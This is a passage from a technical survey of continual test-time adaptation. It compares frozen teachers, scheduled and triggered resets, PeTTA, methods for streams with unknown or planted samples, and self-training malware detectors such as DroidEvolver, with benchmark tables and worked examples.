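| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive | Updating | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

Freezing the teacher made little difference on a single pass, but on the long streams the method worked only with a frozen teacher. However, in the same paper, new statistics without any training reach 31.4% on ImageNet-C and 27.3% on CCC, so the consistency loss with a frozen teacher gave no improvement over new statistics alone. The contrastive loss added about five points. A frozen teacher also suits a contrastive loss because its features stay where the classifier expects them, which prevents the student's features from all rotating away together.

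To look for accumulated errors directly, they counted the pictures that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}^0_i = y_i,\ \hat{y}_i \neq y_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}^0_i$ is the source model's prediction, $\hat{y}_i$ is the adapted model's prediction and $y_i$ is the true class. Averaged over four methods, this share rose during most of the long runs with an updating teacher, but stayed level on every dataset with a frozen teacher. For CoTTA, it kept rising over the 20 passes of ImageNet-C, even though CoTTA had the highest overall accuracy on that dataset. CoTTA corrected more of the source model's errors than it introduced new ones, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the new errors.

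Unlike this count, a second measure doesn't require true labels. They regularly passed the same 150 unlabelled pictures through the network and calculated how many independent directions the features effectively used. This number had dropped sharply, for instance by half, in four of the six cases where a method had fallen below the source model. An operator could track the number on a road camera.

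They then froze the teacher in four complete methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL, a variant of CoTTA. Across five long streams and two batch sizes, the original methods ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases. With a frozen teacher, this happened in three cases.

Freezing lowered CoTTA's accuracy the most, by 17.4 points on 20 passes of ImageNet-C (from 52.8% to 35.4%) and by 11.0 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Sójka and colleagues expect the updating version to collapse eventually, since it keeps misclassifying pictures it once got right. That is a forecast, though, and the 20 passes already covered 1.5 million images. On CCC, freezing raised CoTTA's accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3%.

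Freezing the teacher doesn't protect a student that learns too fast. With a learning rate ten times the usual one, RoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 4.1% with a frozen teacher and 0.2% without. A frozen teacher also cannot improve its labels much. If it labels trucks in fog as cars today, it will still do so next year, and only the student's tendency to follow the general pattern can correct this. In the earlier test on 12 kinds of object, the model learned to recognise knives because the targets improved during training. Freezing the teacher keeps errors from compounding but largely prevents such recoveries.

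### Resetting on a schedule

Press and colleagues' RDumb method adapts the model with EATA's filter and entropy loss but without its weight penalty, and restores the source weights after every 1,000 batches. Errors can therefore build up over at most 64,000 images.

RDumb reached 38.9% accuracy on the middle difficulty of CCC, 3.5 points above EATA, and 46.5% on a single pass of ImageNet-C, 4.7 points above EATA. With a vision transformer on CCC, RDumb reached 50.2%, about eight points above the source model, while EATA fell below the source model.

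Resets cost little in these tests because the model adapts quickly. On corruptions that they had set aside for tuning, the method reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. So a model that restarts every 1,000 batches spends about a fifth of its time catching up. The interval mattered only moderately:

| Batches between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
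|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Resetting the model limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it. On the hardest CCC streams, a Swin transformer reached 8.0% accuracy with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

Sójka and colleagues object that accuracy drops sharply after every reset, which is awkward for a system that people rely on, and that no single reset interval suits every stream. Both points are fair. With the camera that takes one picture a second, the model would reset about every 18 hours and need three and a half hours to recover. A model shared by a fleet of cameras would recover in minutes. But RDumb's average accuracy already includes these drops, and it was still higher than that of any method with a frozen teacher when batches held 64 images.

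Hoang and colleagues also tested resets and found that they did much worse than their own method. But they reset RoTTA after every 1,000 images, or about 16 batches, whereas RDumb, which Press and colleagues proposed, resets after every 1,000 batches. Such frequent resets leave a model little time to adapt. On the skewed CIFAR-10-C stream, the average error was 31.9% with this schedule, 26.0% with a reset after each corruption, and 24.8% with a reset after each full visit to all 15 corruptions. On ImageNet-C, resetting after each full visit instead of every 1,000 images cut the error from 72.8% to 67.6%. Hoang and colleagues' method still did better, with errors of 22.8% and 60.5%, and it didn't need to know when a visit ended.

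### Resetting when something changes

A fixed schedule takes no account of the stream. It may discard a good adaptation in steady fog, or leave a bad one in place for hours. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, triggers resets by a change in the model's predictions. The software keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the prediction entropy $H$, and resets the model when

$$\frac{|H-\mu|}{\sigma} > k$$

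with $k = 2.5$. If the entropy has stayed around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 2.6 triggers a reset and a value of 2.4 does not. A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current prediction differs from a reference built up from the past. It can react when the predicted classes change but the entropy does not.

The tests used nine CCC streams of middle difficulty, each with a million images. The speeds in the table are the number of images between small changes in the corruption, so 1,000 is the fastest:

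| Speed | Source model | RDumb | Reset on entropy | Reset on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8% | 37.4% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| 2,000 | 17.2% | 42.7% | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| 5,000 | 17.5% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The entropy version beat RDumb by 2.6 points on average, and most of that gain came from the fastest streams. At the slowest speed, it led by half a point over three runs, which may be chance. Mishra chose $k$ on CCC itself, whereas Press and colleagues chose their interval on other corruptions. But thresholds of 2.0 and 3.0 gave 43.5% and 42.8%, so a less favourable choice would probably still have beaten RDumb.

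The trigger measures departure from the recent past rather than harm to the model. Sudden snow sets it off even if the model performs well in snow. A slow collapse may never set it off, because the running mean falls along with the entropy. Mishra acknowledges that the signals may fail under severe class imbalance or with noisy pseudo-labels, which are the conditions where a model most needs a reset.

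A reset can also move the weights only part of the way back, as in Mishra's soft reset, $\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\theta$. Soft resets averaged 41.7% on the nine streams, about the same as RDumb's 41.6%. A separate comparison of values for $\lambda$ gives 44.3% at $\lambda = 1/2$, and Mishra doesn't explain the difference.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead restores whole layers and tries to detect when the model is close to collapse. It reached 38.3% averaged over easy, medium and hard streams. With fixed intervals of 10,000 to 50,000 between resets, the same method reached 34.8% to 35.9%, and with an interval of 1,000 it reached only 7.7%. Restoring the half of the layers nearest the output gave 37.9%. Restoring a fifth of the layers gave 35.4%, so resetting too few layers leaves much of the accumulated error in place.

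### PeTTA: slowing down as the model drifts

PeTTA, the method of Hoang and colleagues, never resets the model. Without true labels, an operator can't measure the error rate in their two-cluster theorem, but can measure how far the classes drift.

Before deployment, the software records the mean $\mu_0^y$ and the variances $\Sigma_0^y$ of the network's features for each class $y$. On the stream, it keeps a running mean $\hat\mu_t^y$ of the features of all samples that receive the pseudo-label $y$. The drift of that class is

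$$\gamma_t^y = 1-\exp\left(-(\hat\mu_t^y-\mu_0^y)^T(\Sigma_0^y)^{-1}(\hat\mu_t^y-\mu_0^y)\right)$$

This is 0 when the class is where it started and approaches 1 as it moves away. The average $\bar\gamma_t$ over the classes predicted in the current batch then sets two quantities:

$$\lambda_t = \bar\gamma_t\,\lambda_0, \qquad \alpha_t = (1-\bar\gamma_t)\,\alpha_0$$

$\lambda_0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original weights, and $\alpha_0$ is the student's share in each update of the teacher. On the ImageNet-C streams, $\lambda_0$ is 10 and $\alpha_0$ is 0.001.

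Suppose only one feature of the class "car" has moved, by half a standard deviation. The drift is 0.22, so the penalty has a weight of 2.2 and each update moves the teacher 0.078% of the way toward the student. At two standard deviations, the drift is 0.98 and the teacher almost stops moving. Small shifts in many features have the same effect because their squares add up, so a hundred features that each move by a fifth of a standard deviation also give a drift of 0.98.

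PeTTA's drift measure can rise either because the model is damaged or because the weather has changed. Heavy fog moves the features even if the weights are still the original ones, and PeTTA then adapts more slowly when the model most needs to adapt. Hoang and colleagues expect adaptation to bring the features back towards their old positions, which would lower the drift again.

PeTTA also trains the student to match the source model's predictions, using a term called the anchor loss. For the truck in fog, the source model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to car, 0.2 to truck and 0.1 to bus, and this loss pulls the student towards those same numbers. This preserves the wrong answer but stops the student from becoming certain of it.

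On the 20-visit streams with skewed classes, where RoTTA failed, PeTTA stayed stable. The table shows its error:

| Stream | Source model | PeTTA, visit 1 | PeTTA, visit 20 | PeTTA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 24.3% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.5% | 35.8% | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| DomainNet-126 | 45.3% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% | 60.5% |

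Over 40 visits, the average errors on the three corruption sets were 22.9%, 35.1% and 61.0%. TRIBE got worse in that longer test, but its average error on CIFAR-10-C over the first 20 visits was lower, at 17.5%.

Hoang and colleagues removed parts of PeTTA to see what kept it stable. With neither the weight penalty nor the anchor loss, which tie the model to the source model, the error on ImageNet-C averaged 93.4%. A weight penalty of constant strength reduced it only to 92.9%, while the anchor loss alone reduced it to 68.1%. The full method reached 60.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping predictions close to the source model's, and the drift measure reduced the error further. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the original kind of data, but these can be computed from unlabelled samples. When they were computed from a quarter of the 50,000 clean images, the error on ImageNet-C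 was 61.4%.

### Two results for PeTTA on CCC

On CCC, Hoang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 36% for PeTTA and 17% for the source model (errors of 64% and 83%). Sójka and colleagues report accuracies of 13.4% for PeTTA and 16.8% for the source model. PeTTA roughly doubles the source model's accuracy in the first test, but in the second the source model is more accurate without it.

The streams in the two tests look much alike. Both tests use the middle difficulty, the fastest speed of change and a ResNet-50 that trains on batches of 64. The source model is equally accurate in both, and RoTTA collapses in both. The two papers name different sources for the pretrained weights, but the source model's equal accuracy makes this an unlikely explanation.

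The difference in stream length can't explain the gap either. Hoang and colleagues stopped after 5.1 million images, while Sójka and colleagues used all 7.5 million. If PeTTA were right on 36% of the first 5.1 million images and wrong on every later one, its accuracy over all 7.5 million would still be about 25%.

Two differences remain. Hoang and colleagues used a single stream with one random order, while the later figure averages three seeds. One good run and two collapses could average 13.4%, but the paper doesn't report the individual runs. PeTTA's accuracy with batches of ten was nearly the same, at 13.7%, which suggests a systematic cause. Sójka and colleagues also moved PeTTA's code into their own test framework, and a detail may have changed, such as the source statistics or a setting that Hoang and colleagues carried over from ImageNet-C. Their version did work on 20 passes of ImageNet-C,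 reaching 36.9%, not far from the 39.5% that the original paper reported on a harder, skewed stream. PeTTA's stability on CCC remains unsettled until somebody runs both versions on the same CCC stream.

### How tight the tie should be

A small calculation shows why every tie has a cost. Suppose the pseudo-labels pull one weight towards a value $\hat\theta$ with strength $a$, and a penalty pulls it back to its original value $\theta_0$ with strength $\lambda$. The weight settles at

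$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

When the two strengths are equal, the model moves halfway to $\hat\theta$, whether $\hat\theta$ is an improvement or a mistake, because the formula doesn't depend on the true labels. A tie can do better only if it tightens when the model's labels are bad, which PeTTA's drift measure and the triggered resets are meant to achieve.

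The momentum of an averaged teacher shows the same trade in practice. Sójka and colleagues varied it on streams of 20 passes, with these accuracies:

| Stream and method | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, AdaContrast | 79.3% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 14.9% | 55.9% | 68.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-C, AdaContrast | 5.4% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
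| ImageNet-C, CoTTA | 23.6% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

In three of the four rows, a teacher that updated very slowly beat a frozen one. But the best momentum depends on the method, the data and, as the earlier test with 100 passes showed, the length of the stream, so an operator who doesn't know how long the model will run can't choose it in advance.

Researchers even disagree about whether to tighten or loosen the tie when conditions change. PeTTA's teacher takes less from the student when the features have moved a long way, while the teacher in *CTTA-T*, the method for text classifiers, takes more. *CTTA-T* tracks the main directions in which the features of all texts so far vary. It treats a large change in these directions as a new domain, where the teacher should take in more of what the student has just learned. This is sensible if the student labels the new texts fairly well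 but dangerous otherwise, so *CTTA-T* also filters out inconsistent predictions and randomly restores some of the teacher's weights.

Sójka and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same long streams, with batches of 64. The average in the last column also includes ImageNet-R:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 | CCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5% | 18.0% | 54.7% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
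| New statistics only | 79.1% | 31.4% | 54.4% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 61.9% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 59.0% | 37.0% | 53.3% |
| PeTTA | 83.7% | 36.9% | 57.2% | 13.4% | 46.6% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 45.6% | 8.3% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 56.0% | 26.3% | 45.1% |
| AdaContrast | 81.8% | 18.8% | 61.7% | 2.4% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 64.4% | 23.6% | 50.4% |

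RDumb, the crudest method, had the best average. Both it and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher beat the source model on every stream. With batches of ten, this version of AdaContrast led RDumb by 48.8% to 46.2%. If RDumb still reset after 1,000 batches, it had only 10,000 images between resets, fewer than it needs to reach its best accuracy. Skewed classes would hurt the methods that compute statistics from each batch, but none of these streams had them.

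As a compromise, Sójka and colleagues let the teacher learn during the first of the 20 passes and then froze it. CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 45.0%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost by freezing the teacher from the start. On DomainNet-126, the same change lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%, below the source model's 54.7%, apparently because the teacher had already picked up errors before it was frozen.

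## Streams with samples that fit no known class or were planted by an attacker

Tying an adapting model to its source model limits how far wrong labels can move it, but doesn't remove the samples that cause those labels. Some of the road camera's pictures will show things outside the model's classes, and an attacker might add pictures designed to make the model fail. A stream that mixes such samples, or pure noise, with ordinary ones is called contaminated.

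### Why an unknown object can get a confident label

The road camera's model divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it knows. An electric scooter must therefore come out as a car, truck, bus or bicycle, and each of these labels is wrong. If a share $\kappa$ of the stream belongs to no known class and the model labels a share $a$ of the other samples correctly, the noise rate is

$$1-(1-\kappa)\,a$$

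Suppose a model assigns a known class to every sample in a stream, but half the samples belong to no known class. If it labels the other half with 80% accuracy, 60% of all its pseudo-labels are wrong. Even if it labelled that half perfectly, 50% would still be wrong.

Low confidence doesn't reliably identify these samples. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a real car gets scores of 9 for car, 6 for truck and 5 for bus, and a scooter gets 3, 0 and −1. The model gives both a 94% probability of being a car. The probabilities don't show that the scooter matches every class poorly. Some detectors therefore use the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, which is 9.07 for the car and 3.07 for the scooter.

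Severe corruption makes known and unknown classes harder to separate. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *Back to Source* that it can squeeze the features of both into one region. In fog, for example, a model may become uncertain about bicycles, a known class, but still give confident labels to some scooters, an unknown one. Entropy minimisation then makes the model more confident in the scooters' labels, and the update also changes the scores of known vehicles with similar features.

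### SoTTA

Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed an early method for contaminated streams in *SoTTA*. They found that samples from outside the model's classes get lower confidence on average, and that the model tends to put them into a few classes, a tendency that was strongest for random noise.

SoTTA uses both observations. It keeps a memory of 64 samples and adds a new one only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which is 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C. Like NOTE, it balances the predicted classes in memory by replacing samples from the largest class with new ones. After every 64 samples of the stream, the model trains on the memory with sharpness-aware updates like SAR's. The model's normalisation statistics are a running average computed from the memory, so no single batch determines them.

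For each corruption, Gong and colleagues mixed 10,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images with as many foreign ones and measured accuracy only on the CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | No foreign images | Photographs of other classes | Handwritten digits | Random pixels | Planted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| New statistics only | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
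| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 68.9% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 36.0% | 70.9% |
| RoTTA | 75.5% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 84.5% |

Foreign samples reduce accuracy by distorting the statistics and by adding wrong labels. With random pixels, the method that only replaces the statistics lost 23.6 points, although it trains on no labels, so most of Tent's loss of 28.9 points probably came from distorted statistics. With photographs of other classes, that method lost only 1.8 points and Tent lost 6.7, so most of Tent's loss there came from wrong labels. EATA's entropy limit did not protect it, and its accuracy fell below the source model's on two of the streams.

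The confidence threshold, the "screening-out" step that SoTTA is named for, contributed less to its accuracy than the sharpness-aware updates did. Averaged over the five streams, the threshold alone gave 20.0% accuracy, far below the source model, and the model failed even when the stream contained no foreign samples. Sharpness-aware updates alone gave 75.4%. Adding the threshold raised this to 78.0%, adding class balance instead raised it to 79.6%, and all three together reached 81.9%.

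On ImageNet-C, SoTTA was weakest where the foreign samples most resembled ordinary ones. Random pixels lowered its accuracy only from 39.8% to 39.0%, but photographs from CIFAR-100 lowered it to 27.9%, about the same as SAR's 27.6%. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) compared SoTTA with SAR and two methods designed for unknown classes. They found that the methods only imperfectly keep unknown samples out of their updates and have difficulty recognising known classes while rejecting unknown ones.

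### Newer methods for unknown classes

Several newer methods train the model to be less certain about suspicious samples, rather than only discarding them. UniEnt, one of the methods that Li and Shelhamer tested, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on samples that probably belong to a known class and raises it on the rest. This teaches the model to be unsure about unknown objects, such as scooters. But if the method mistakes a truck in fog for an unknown object, it also teaches the model to be unsure about trucks.

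UAPA, a method from Hu and colleagues, sorts samples by how closely their features match the nearest class direction in a frozen copy of the source model, and by how little total evidence the adapting model's raw scores contain relative to the rest of the batch. Like UniEnt, it then lowers the entropy of predictions on accepted samples and raises it on rejected ones. It also pulls accepted samples towards a running average of their class and pushes rejected ones away from all classes.

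Hu and colleagues mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 images with equally many corrupted photographs of house numbers. The last column shows how many unknown samples still get through when the limit is loose enough to accept 95% of the known ones:

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | Unknown samples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| New statistics only | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Tent | 79.1% | 95.8% |
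| EATA | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| SAR | 78.4% | 96.1% |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 37.3% |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 13.6% |

Tent, EATA and SAR were less accurate than the source model and worse at recognising unknown samples. UAPA's advantage is almost entirely in rejecting unknown samples, since replacing the statistics alone gave nearly the same accuracy on known classes. How well it rejects them depends on how much they differ from the known classes. When Hu and colleagues split the CIFAR classes into known and unknown ones, UAPA accepted 88.0% of the unknown samples. On a harder set with 200 classes, it accepted 81.1% with a ResNet-50 and 95.4% with a vision transformer. Hu and colleagues ran every test with a single random seed.

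*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) attributes the conflict between recognizing known classes and rejecting unknown samples to the entropy losses, and proposes a separate loss term for each aim. Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*, found that performance closely follows the gap in entropy between known and unknown samples. Their method tries to widen that gap.

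DOCO, a method by Yang and colleagues, doesn't use class labels in its updates. It freezes the network and trains only a few extra input vectors. For each batch, it splits the samples into two groups by their distance from the nearest class direction. It then takes one gradient step on the vectors to bring the mean and spread of the closer group's features nearer to those of the source data. Applying the adjusted vectors to the other group as well removes some of the effect of changed conditions, such as fog, and makes unknown objects easier to spot. An unknown sample in the closer group distorts these statistics but doesn't pull the model towards a particular class. But because the split always produces two groups, DOCO leaves some known samples out of the update even when a batch contains no unknown ones.

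Matching the averages doesn't ensure that the predicted classes are right. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beyond Domain Alignment* with four classes whose features point north, south, east and west. If corruption turns every feature by 180 degrees, the mean, the spread and all the similarities between samples stay the same, but every prediction is wrong.

They then ran a steadier version of DOCO on ImageNet-C images mixed with an equal number of unknown images. Of the known images that the method correctly kept as known, 25.4% still got the wrong class. Their counts imply that the method set aside about 40% of all known images, and that about 74% of those had wrong labels. The split therefore selected better labels, but it also discarded many usable images.

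Bian and colleagues add a small network, trained before deployment on labelled pairs of clean and corrupted images to undo the corruption. It stays frozen on the stream, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot damage it. Accuracy on known classes was 38.5% for the source model, 53.5% for EATA, 54.1% for DOCO and 61.0% for the new method. EATA gained 15 points over the source model even though half the stream came from unknown classes. The test used a vision transformer, which has no batch statistics for unknown samples to distort.

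### Activity sensors and machine faults

Wang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Clean Data*, tested contamination on time series. One dataset contains readings from smartphone sensors, from which a model has to recognise what a person is doing. The other contains signals from machines with and without bearing faults. In each batch, half of the samples were ordinary and half were contaminated in one of five ways:

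- samples planted to disrupt the adaptation
- similar recordings from another source, such as people running and jumping, or a bearing fault recorded on different equipment
- unrelated recordings of environmental sounds
- random noise
- ordinary samples with one of ten distortions, such as a sensor might produce, at five levels of severity

The researchers started from ACCUP, an existing method for time series with a contrastive loss that pairs samples by pseudo-label. They replaced this loss with one that uses no class labels. Every pair of samples $j$ and $k$ in a batch contributes

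$$-\,\omega_j\,\omega_k\,\exp\left(-\frac{d_{jk}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the distance between their features and $\sigma$ sets how far the attraction reaches. Minimising this pulls nearby samples together, and a weak repulsion stops them all from merging. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0.08 for a completely uncertain prediction to 0.92 for a certain one, so two certain samples attract each other about 150 times as strongly as two uncertain ones at the same distance. A sensor reading of an unknown activity can still disturb the features if the model is confident about it, but the loss doesn't tie it to a class.

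The table shows macro-F1 on the ordinary samples. This score combines, for each class, how many of its samples the model finds and how many of its predictions of that class are right, and then averages over the classes. Each figure is an average over five pairs of source and target data, with three runs of each:

| Data and method | Planted | Similar | Unrelated | Noise | Distorted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
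| Machine faults, RoTTA | 91.1 | 37.5 | 62.0 | 84.8 | 43.1 | 63.7 |
| Machine faults, SoTTA | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Machine faults, ACCUP | 84.6 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| Machine faults, ACCUP with new loss | 92.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Activities, RoTTA | 84.8 | 65.8 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 49.5 | 73.9 |
| Activities, SoTTA | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
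| Activities, ACCUP | 87.0 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Activities, ACCUP with new loss | 86.5 | 82.7 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 82.8 | 84.8 |

On machine-fault data, the new loss improved ACCUP by 7 to 17 points under every kind of contamination. On activity data, the average gain was only about one point, and the new loss did slightly worse with planted samples. Some wrong pairs remain even without the labels. On the activity data, 93% of the attraction was between samples of the same class when the stream was clean, but only 67% when the stream contained similar recordings from elsewhere.

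RoTTA's results show that a method's ranking on one kind of data is a poor guide to its performance on another. It was the second most robust method in SoTTA's image tests, but similar recordings reduced its score on machine faults to 37.5.

Neither comparison includes the source model, so we can't tell which methods did better than no adaptation. SoTTA's scores hardly changed with the type of contamination, which suggests that it barely updated the model. If so, the source model's scores may be close to 81 and 82, and original ACCUP may have gained little or nothing on machine faults.

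### Planted samples

A frozen model classifies each picture separately, so one person's picture cannot change the label of another's. Adaptation removes this protection. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that planted samples can make a model misclassify unaltered samples in the same batch, by distorting the batch-normalisation statistics that all the samples share or by influencing the weight update.

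An attacker who planted ten images in a batch of 200 ImageNet-C images could make the model give a chosen ordinary image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of attempts with each of six adaptation methods. The attack was harder on the smaller images of CIFAR-10-C, where ten planted images succeeded in about a quarter of attempts and forty succeeded in 83% to 93%. Planted images can also increase errors across a whole batch. Twenty of them raised Tent's error on the ordinary ImageNet-C images from 45.5% to 75.0%.

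These figures are close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other samples in the batch. An attacker who only drives past the road camera has neither advantage, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks without this knowledge to be harder.

They also tested defences. Training the source model to resist small malicious changes greatly reduced the success rate when there were few planted samples, but 32 planted samples in a batch of 200 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Blending the batch statistics with those from the original training data also helped, as did using only the original statistics in the last layers. Combining these last two measures lowered the success rate by about 50% for a standard model and 40% for a resistant one, with almost no loss of accuracy, though more planted samples could still overcome them.

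*MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with the median, and considers attackers who know about the defence. Suppose a batch contains 180 ordinary pictures with values near 1 in some channel and 20 planted ones with a value of 21. The mean rises from 1 to 3, while the median stays near 1. Using the median protects the statistics but not the weight update. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that operators can wrap around existing adaptation methods.

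SoTTA reached 84.5% accuracy on the stream with planted samples, which was higher than its accuracy on the clean stream. RoTTA also scored higher on the stream with planted samples. The attack apparently failed against both methods, and the planted images may even have served as extra training data. The attack exploits statistics computed from the current batch, whereas both methods take their statistics from a memory. Wu and colleagues caution that methods which adapt very differently need an attack designed for them, so the two scores may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows how the memory works.

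## Malware detectors that learn from their own verdicts

The attackers in the last section had to plant samples that would distort a batch. To corrupt a detector that trains on its own verdicts, malware authors only have to write a program that it classifies as harmless, which they try to do anyway. The detector will then learn that such programs are harmless.

A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign. It usually works from a list of features, such as the permissions an Android app requests and the system functions it calls. Its inputs change quickly. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) used Windows malware from 2024 for its tests. Each month of that malware contained 81 to 126 families of related programs, and 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared the month before.

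True labels arrive late, if at all. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of new Android malware samples at about 300,000 a month and says an analyst can process about 80 a day. At that rate, one month's samples would keep about 170 analysts busy full time for a month. Antivirus companies can take weeks to agree on a new variant.

The two possible errors also have different costs. A missed banking trojan can empty somebody's account, while a false alarm blocks a harmless app. But most apps are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more alarms than anyone can check. Most papers in this field therefore report the F1 score for the malicious class,

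$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious programs caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of malicious programs missed. Correct verdicts on harmless programs don't count, because a detector that calls everything harmless would get nearly all of them right.

### How a new family becomes harmless

Suppose a new family of banking trojans appears, and the detector receives 100 samples in the first month. It gives 20 of them a 70% probability of being malicious and the other 80 a 20% probability. If the next model trains on all these verdicts, its training set will label 20 of the samples "malicious" and 80 "benign". A model that learns the most common label among similar programs will then classify the whole family as benign, including the 20 samples that the old model detected.

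Malware researchers use the term self-poisoning for a detector reinforcing its own errors by training on its wrong verdicts. This is the same process as confirmation bias, except that malware authors profit from it.

An ordinary confidence threshold makes the labels in this example worse. A threshold of 0.75 keeps the 80 wrong labels, because the model is 80% confident that those programs are harmless, and discards the 20 correct ones, in which it is only 70% confident.

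The overall noise rate can be low even when most malicious apps are mislabelled. *ADAPT* tested a frozen XGBoost model, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on Android apps from 2020 and 2021, of which 3.9% were malicious. The model raised a false alarm on 0.66% of the harmless apps and missed 65.6% of the malicious ones. In 1,000 such apps, about 32 verdicts are wrong, a noise rate of only 3%, but 26 of the 39 malicious apps are labelled "benign".

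### DroidEvolver

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, presented an Android detector that updates itself without any true labels after its initial training. Xu (2018), in *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform*, divides the updating into three decisions: when to change, what to learn from and how to change. The system works as follows:

1. It trains a pool of five linear models on labelled apps, each with a different online learning algorithm, meaning one that can update on a single sample at a time.
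2. When a new app arrives, the system compares each model's verdict with that model's verdicts on a buffer of recent apps. The result is a score called the juvenilisation indicator. If the score shows that a model's verdicts have become inconsistent, the system marks the model as ageing.
3. The models that are not ageing add up their weighted scores. The sum decides the verdict, which also becomes the pseudo-label.
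4. The ageing models train on the app with this pseudo-label. The system also adds features that it has not met before, such as new system functions.

Xu and colleagues trained the pool on 6,286 apps from 2011, and it reached an F1 of 95.27%. On 57,539 apps from the next five years, its F1 fell by an average of only 1.06% a year.

### What the re-examination found

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from this evaluation and retested DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. The system's performance decayed rapidly as the models learned from their own wrong labels. Kan and colleagues traced this to flaws in how DroidEvolver produces its pseudo-labels and feeds them back into the models.

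One of the biases was the mix of apps. DroidEvolver's data contained 34,722 malicious apps and 33,294 harmless ones, while most apps in real collections are harmless. A detector might catch 95% of malware and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless apps. If half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 475 and raises 25 false alarms, for an F1 of 95%. If 100 are malicious, it catches 95 and raises 45 false alarms, and the F1 drops to 79%. The share of wrong labels among the same detector's "malicious" verdicts rises from 5% to 32%. A balanced test therefore inflates the F1 and hides much of the label noise that self-training has to cope with.

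Kan and colleagues built DroidEvolver++, an improved version of DroidEvolver, and tested how much label noise the update could tolerate. They still consider pseudo-labels promising if the system uses only high-quality ones.

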